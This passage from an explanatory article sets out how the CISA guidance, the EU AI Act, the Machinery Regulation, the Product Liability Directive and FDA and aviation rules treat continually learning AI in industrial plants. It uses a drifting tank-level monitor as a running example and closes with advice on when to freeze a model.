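- disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- follow a policy on how they may use the plant's data
- let the operator disable AI features under agreed conditions.

If an AI system's outputs fall below set limits for performance or safety, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. This works only if people can still run the process without the AI, so the guidance warns about the loss of manual skills. Where AI actively changes control logic, CISA recommends using safety limits, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state to determine when a person has to intervene. It considers large language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions.

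These recommendations are voluntary. They advise operators to keep refining their models with new plant data, but also to validate models before deployment. These two aims conflict in practice, and operators must resolve the conflict themselves because the guidance does not specify how long to hold data or how much a model may change between validations. The NSA (2025), which co-wrote the guidance, recommends in its announcement that operators adopt AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. Following that advice would avoid the conflict in many plants.

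### The EU's AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. In industry, these include AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and in certain regulated products such as pressure equipment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for utilities, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

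The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A model that a plant uses only to optimise performance, or for quality control unrelated to safety, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Many soft sensors and inspection models will therefore fall outside these rules. The tank monitor probably will too, because the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude systems that only predict a historical average. A neural network doing the same job in a waterworks could still be a high-risk system.

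Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. In the tank example, logs kept for only six months would reach back from day 200 to about day 17, so they would not cover the start of the drift or the unexplained change to the gauge's settings shortly before it.

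Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn must design them to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The plant that stopped inspecting line B because its model wrongly estimated no defects there had such a feedback loop. Article 15 also requires measures against poisoning, where appropriate. A provider can meet both requirements and still be unable to tell afterwards whether a feedback loop or poisoning caused an error.

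A changed system needs a new assessment if the change is a substantial modification. Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a continually learning system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

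This exception could allow many changes. A provider might describe the tank monitor's rule as "the mean follows the last 30 readings". All 200 updates would match that description, including the ones that led to the overfilling. But the exception covers predetermined changes to performance as well as to the system, so a provider should arguably also state how far performance may change, for example by keeping the mean within 40 mm of its original value. For utilities, providers normally carry out the assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve the description beforehand.

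Under the European Union's amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment does not specify whether learned changes can count as design changes. Nightly updates under an unchanged learning rule probably would not count, even though the model might behave quite differently after a year.

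### The EU's Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* on machinery applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines with moving parts and their safety components, including software. It excludes machinery specially designed for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine the installations' safety. A gauge and its monitor would probably fall outside the regulation unless somebody supplied them as part of a machine it covers.

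The regulation applies special rules to "self-evolving behaviour", a term missing from its list of definitions. An independent body must assess safety components that behave this way through machine learning. The manufacturer must include in its risk assessment the hazards it can foresee from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.

Under Annex III, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. For example, a robot could learn a faster path between two points but not to leave its defined movement space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

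The annex requires two kinds of record that would help an inquiry. The machine must be able to keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. If the system is self-evolving, the machine must also be able to record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for one year. It is unclear whether the five-year log covers parameters that a machine changes by itself, because nobody uploads them. If it does not, an investigator might have a complete list of software versions but no record of what the model learned between them.

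Both kinds of record exist only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A plant that wants them for its own investigations should secure access by contract.

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III also requires a machine to collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in its software, and of changes to its software or configuration. Such records make evidence of possible compromise, like the unexplained write to the tank gauge's settings, more likely to survive. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint position of machinery manufacturers, asked for more time, citing concern that companies and authorities might interpret some requirements differently because they have to align with other new laws. The EU's July 2026 changes to the regulation include no such delay.

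According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), those changes make the Machinery Regulation the primary framework for AI with a safety function in a machine. The European Commission must add requirements equivalent to those of the AI Act, including those on logs and feedback loops, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, the regulation's existing rules on self-evolving behaviour apply without these additions.

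### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation govern how companies design and supply systems. The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers who pays when a defective product causes harm. It treats software as a product and does not require the injured person to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Only individuals can claim under it, for injury and for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. A worker hurt by the overflowing tank could sue the monitor's manufacturer, but the plant would have to rely on its contract or on other national law to recover the value of its lost product.

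Under Article 7, courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. A manufacturer therefore could not end the dispute just by proving that the monitor had followed its rule for 200 nights, because the worker could reply that a monitor that learns to accept any slow drift is unsafe by design. Under Article 11, a manufacturer also cannot defend itself by showing that the defect arose only after sale if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control.

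The directive's rules on evidence make such a case easier to prove. Under Article 9, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the worker has shown that the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer fails to do so, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the worker and the worker shows that the presumed fact is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, so it has a strong reason to keep checkpoints and training records that support its account.

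A presumption determines who has to prove something, so an award of damages that relies on one does not establish what happened in the tank. Article 13 does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person merely because a third party, such as an intruder, contributed to harm that a defect also caused. If the monitor was defective because it could not withstand slow drift from either fouling or falsification, the worker could win without the court deciding which one occurred.

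The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, but some of the records that could settle a claim may disappear long before then.

| Record | Minimum time available |
|---|---|
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26) | 6 months |
| Safety decisions of self-evolving machinery (Machinery Regulation, Annex III) | 1 year after collection |
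| Interventions and uploaded safety software (Machinery Regulation, Annex III) | 5 years after upload |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 18) | 10 years after it goes on the market |

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that, after a correction to the text, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Progress has been slow. In June 2026 the legal blog Inside Privacy reported that Hungary had adopted its law and nine other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, had published bills. That is 10 of the 27 EU countries, in line with the estimate of about a third in Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The rules may differ between countries because the directive leaves some choices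 to them.

A monitor sold in 2025 would normally remain under the older liability rules. However, the directive's preamble treats a product that has changed substantially through continuous learning as newly supplied at the time of the change. To establish that date, a court would need the plant or the manufacturer to have kept the model's versions.

### Planned changes in medicine and aviation

US medical-device law has a more developed way to approve changes in advance. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. A manufacturer that follows the plan can make the listed changes without applying again for each one.

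The FDA's final guidance on AI devices, from December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device describe the specific changes and explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change. The plan should also assess the benefits and risks. The changes may be automatic, but they must stay within the device's intended use.

A similar plan for the tank monitor could allow its mean to move by up to 40 mm, require a monthly dipstick measurement, and stop the learning if the gauge and dipstick differ by more than 10 mm. If the gauge drifted by 1 mm a night, the measurement on day 30 would show a difference of 30 mm, and the learning would stop. An investigator could then compare what the monitor did with what the plan allowed. The AI Act's exception for predetermined changes is similar, but the FDA reviews the plan, while under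 the Act a provider of AI for utilities can normally assess its own.

Aviation regulators have been more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that stop learning before approval and excludes learning in operation. Engineers can still retrain such a model on the ground, but they must treat the result as a new version. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which changes.

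According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the EU's July 2026 amendments extend the Commission's duty to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Those requirements include one on feedback loops in continually learning systems, but the amendments contain no specific rule on learning in flight.

### When to freeze a model

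Freezing a model makes an error much easier to investigate. The version that made the error still exists, earlier test results still apply to it, and nobody can alter it through new training data. If the industrial process hardly changes, updating the model brings little benefit.

If the process changes, a frozen model can become unsafe. In the bioreactor run with a new culture medium, the frozen model's ammonium error was about six times that of the model retrained daily. A monitor with a fixed mean may also raise a false alarm every night after a harmless change in the filling level, and operators who get used to ignoring it may miss a real fault.

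The choice therefore depends largely on whether the process changes faster than people can check updates. For a catalyst that ages over two years, it may be enough to make controlled updates monthly and freeze the model between them. But if a plant changes feedstock every ten days and approval takes thirty, each new model will fit a feedstock that the plant used three changes ago. The plant might do better with a library of frozen models that engineers have tested in advance, one for each known feedstock. An unfamiliar feedstock would still need a new model or a return to laboratory measurements.

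A system with a continually learning model can still have safety protection that doesn't learn. In the tank example, a separate float switch could close the inlet at a fixed height, regardless of the gauge reading or what the monitor had learned. It would probably have prevented the overfilling, and its activation would have alerted staff to the faulty gauge.

Equipment that does not learn also fails if nobody maintains it. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a tank's level gauge stuck while the tank was filling with petrol. The gauge had stuck 14 times in the preceding months. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow but did not work because workers had not fitted the padlock needed to keep it in its operating position. The tank overflowed, and the explosion injured more than 40 people. Neither the gauge nor the switch used machine learning, so freezing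 a model would not have removed the need to test the equipment around it.
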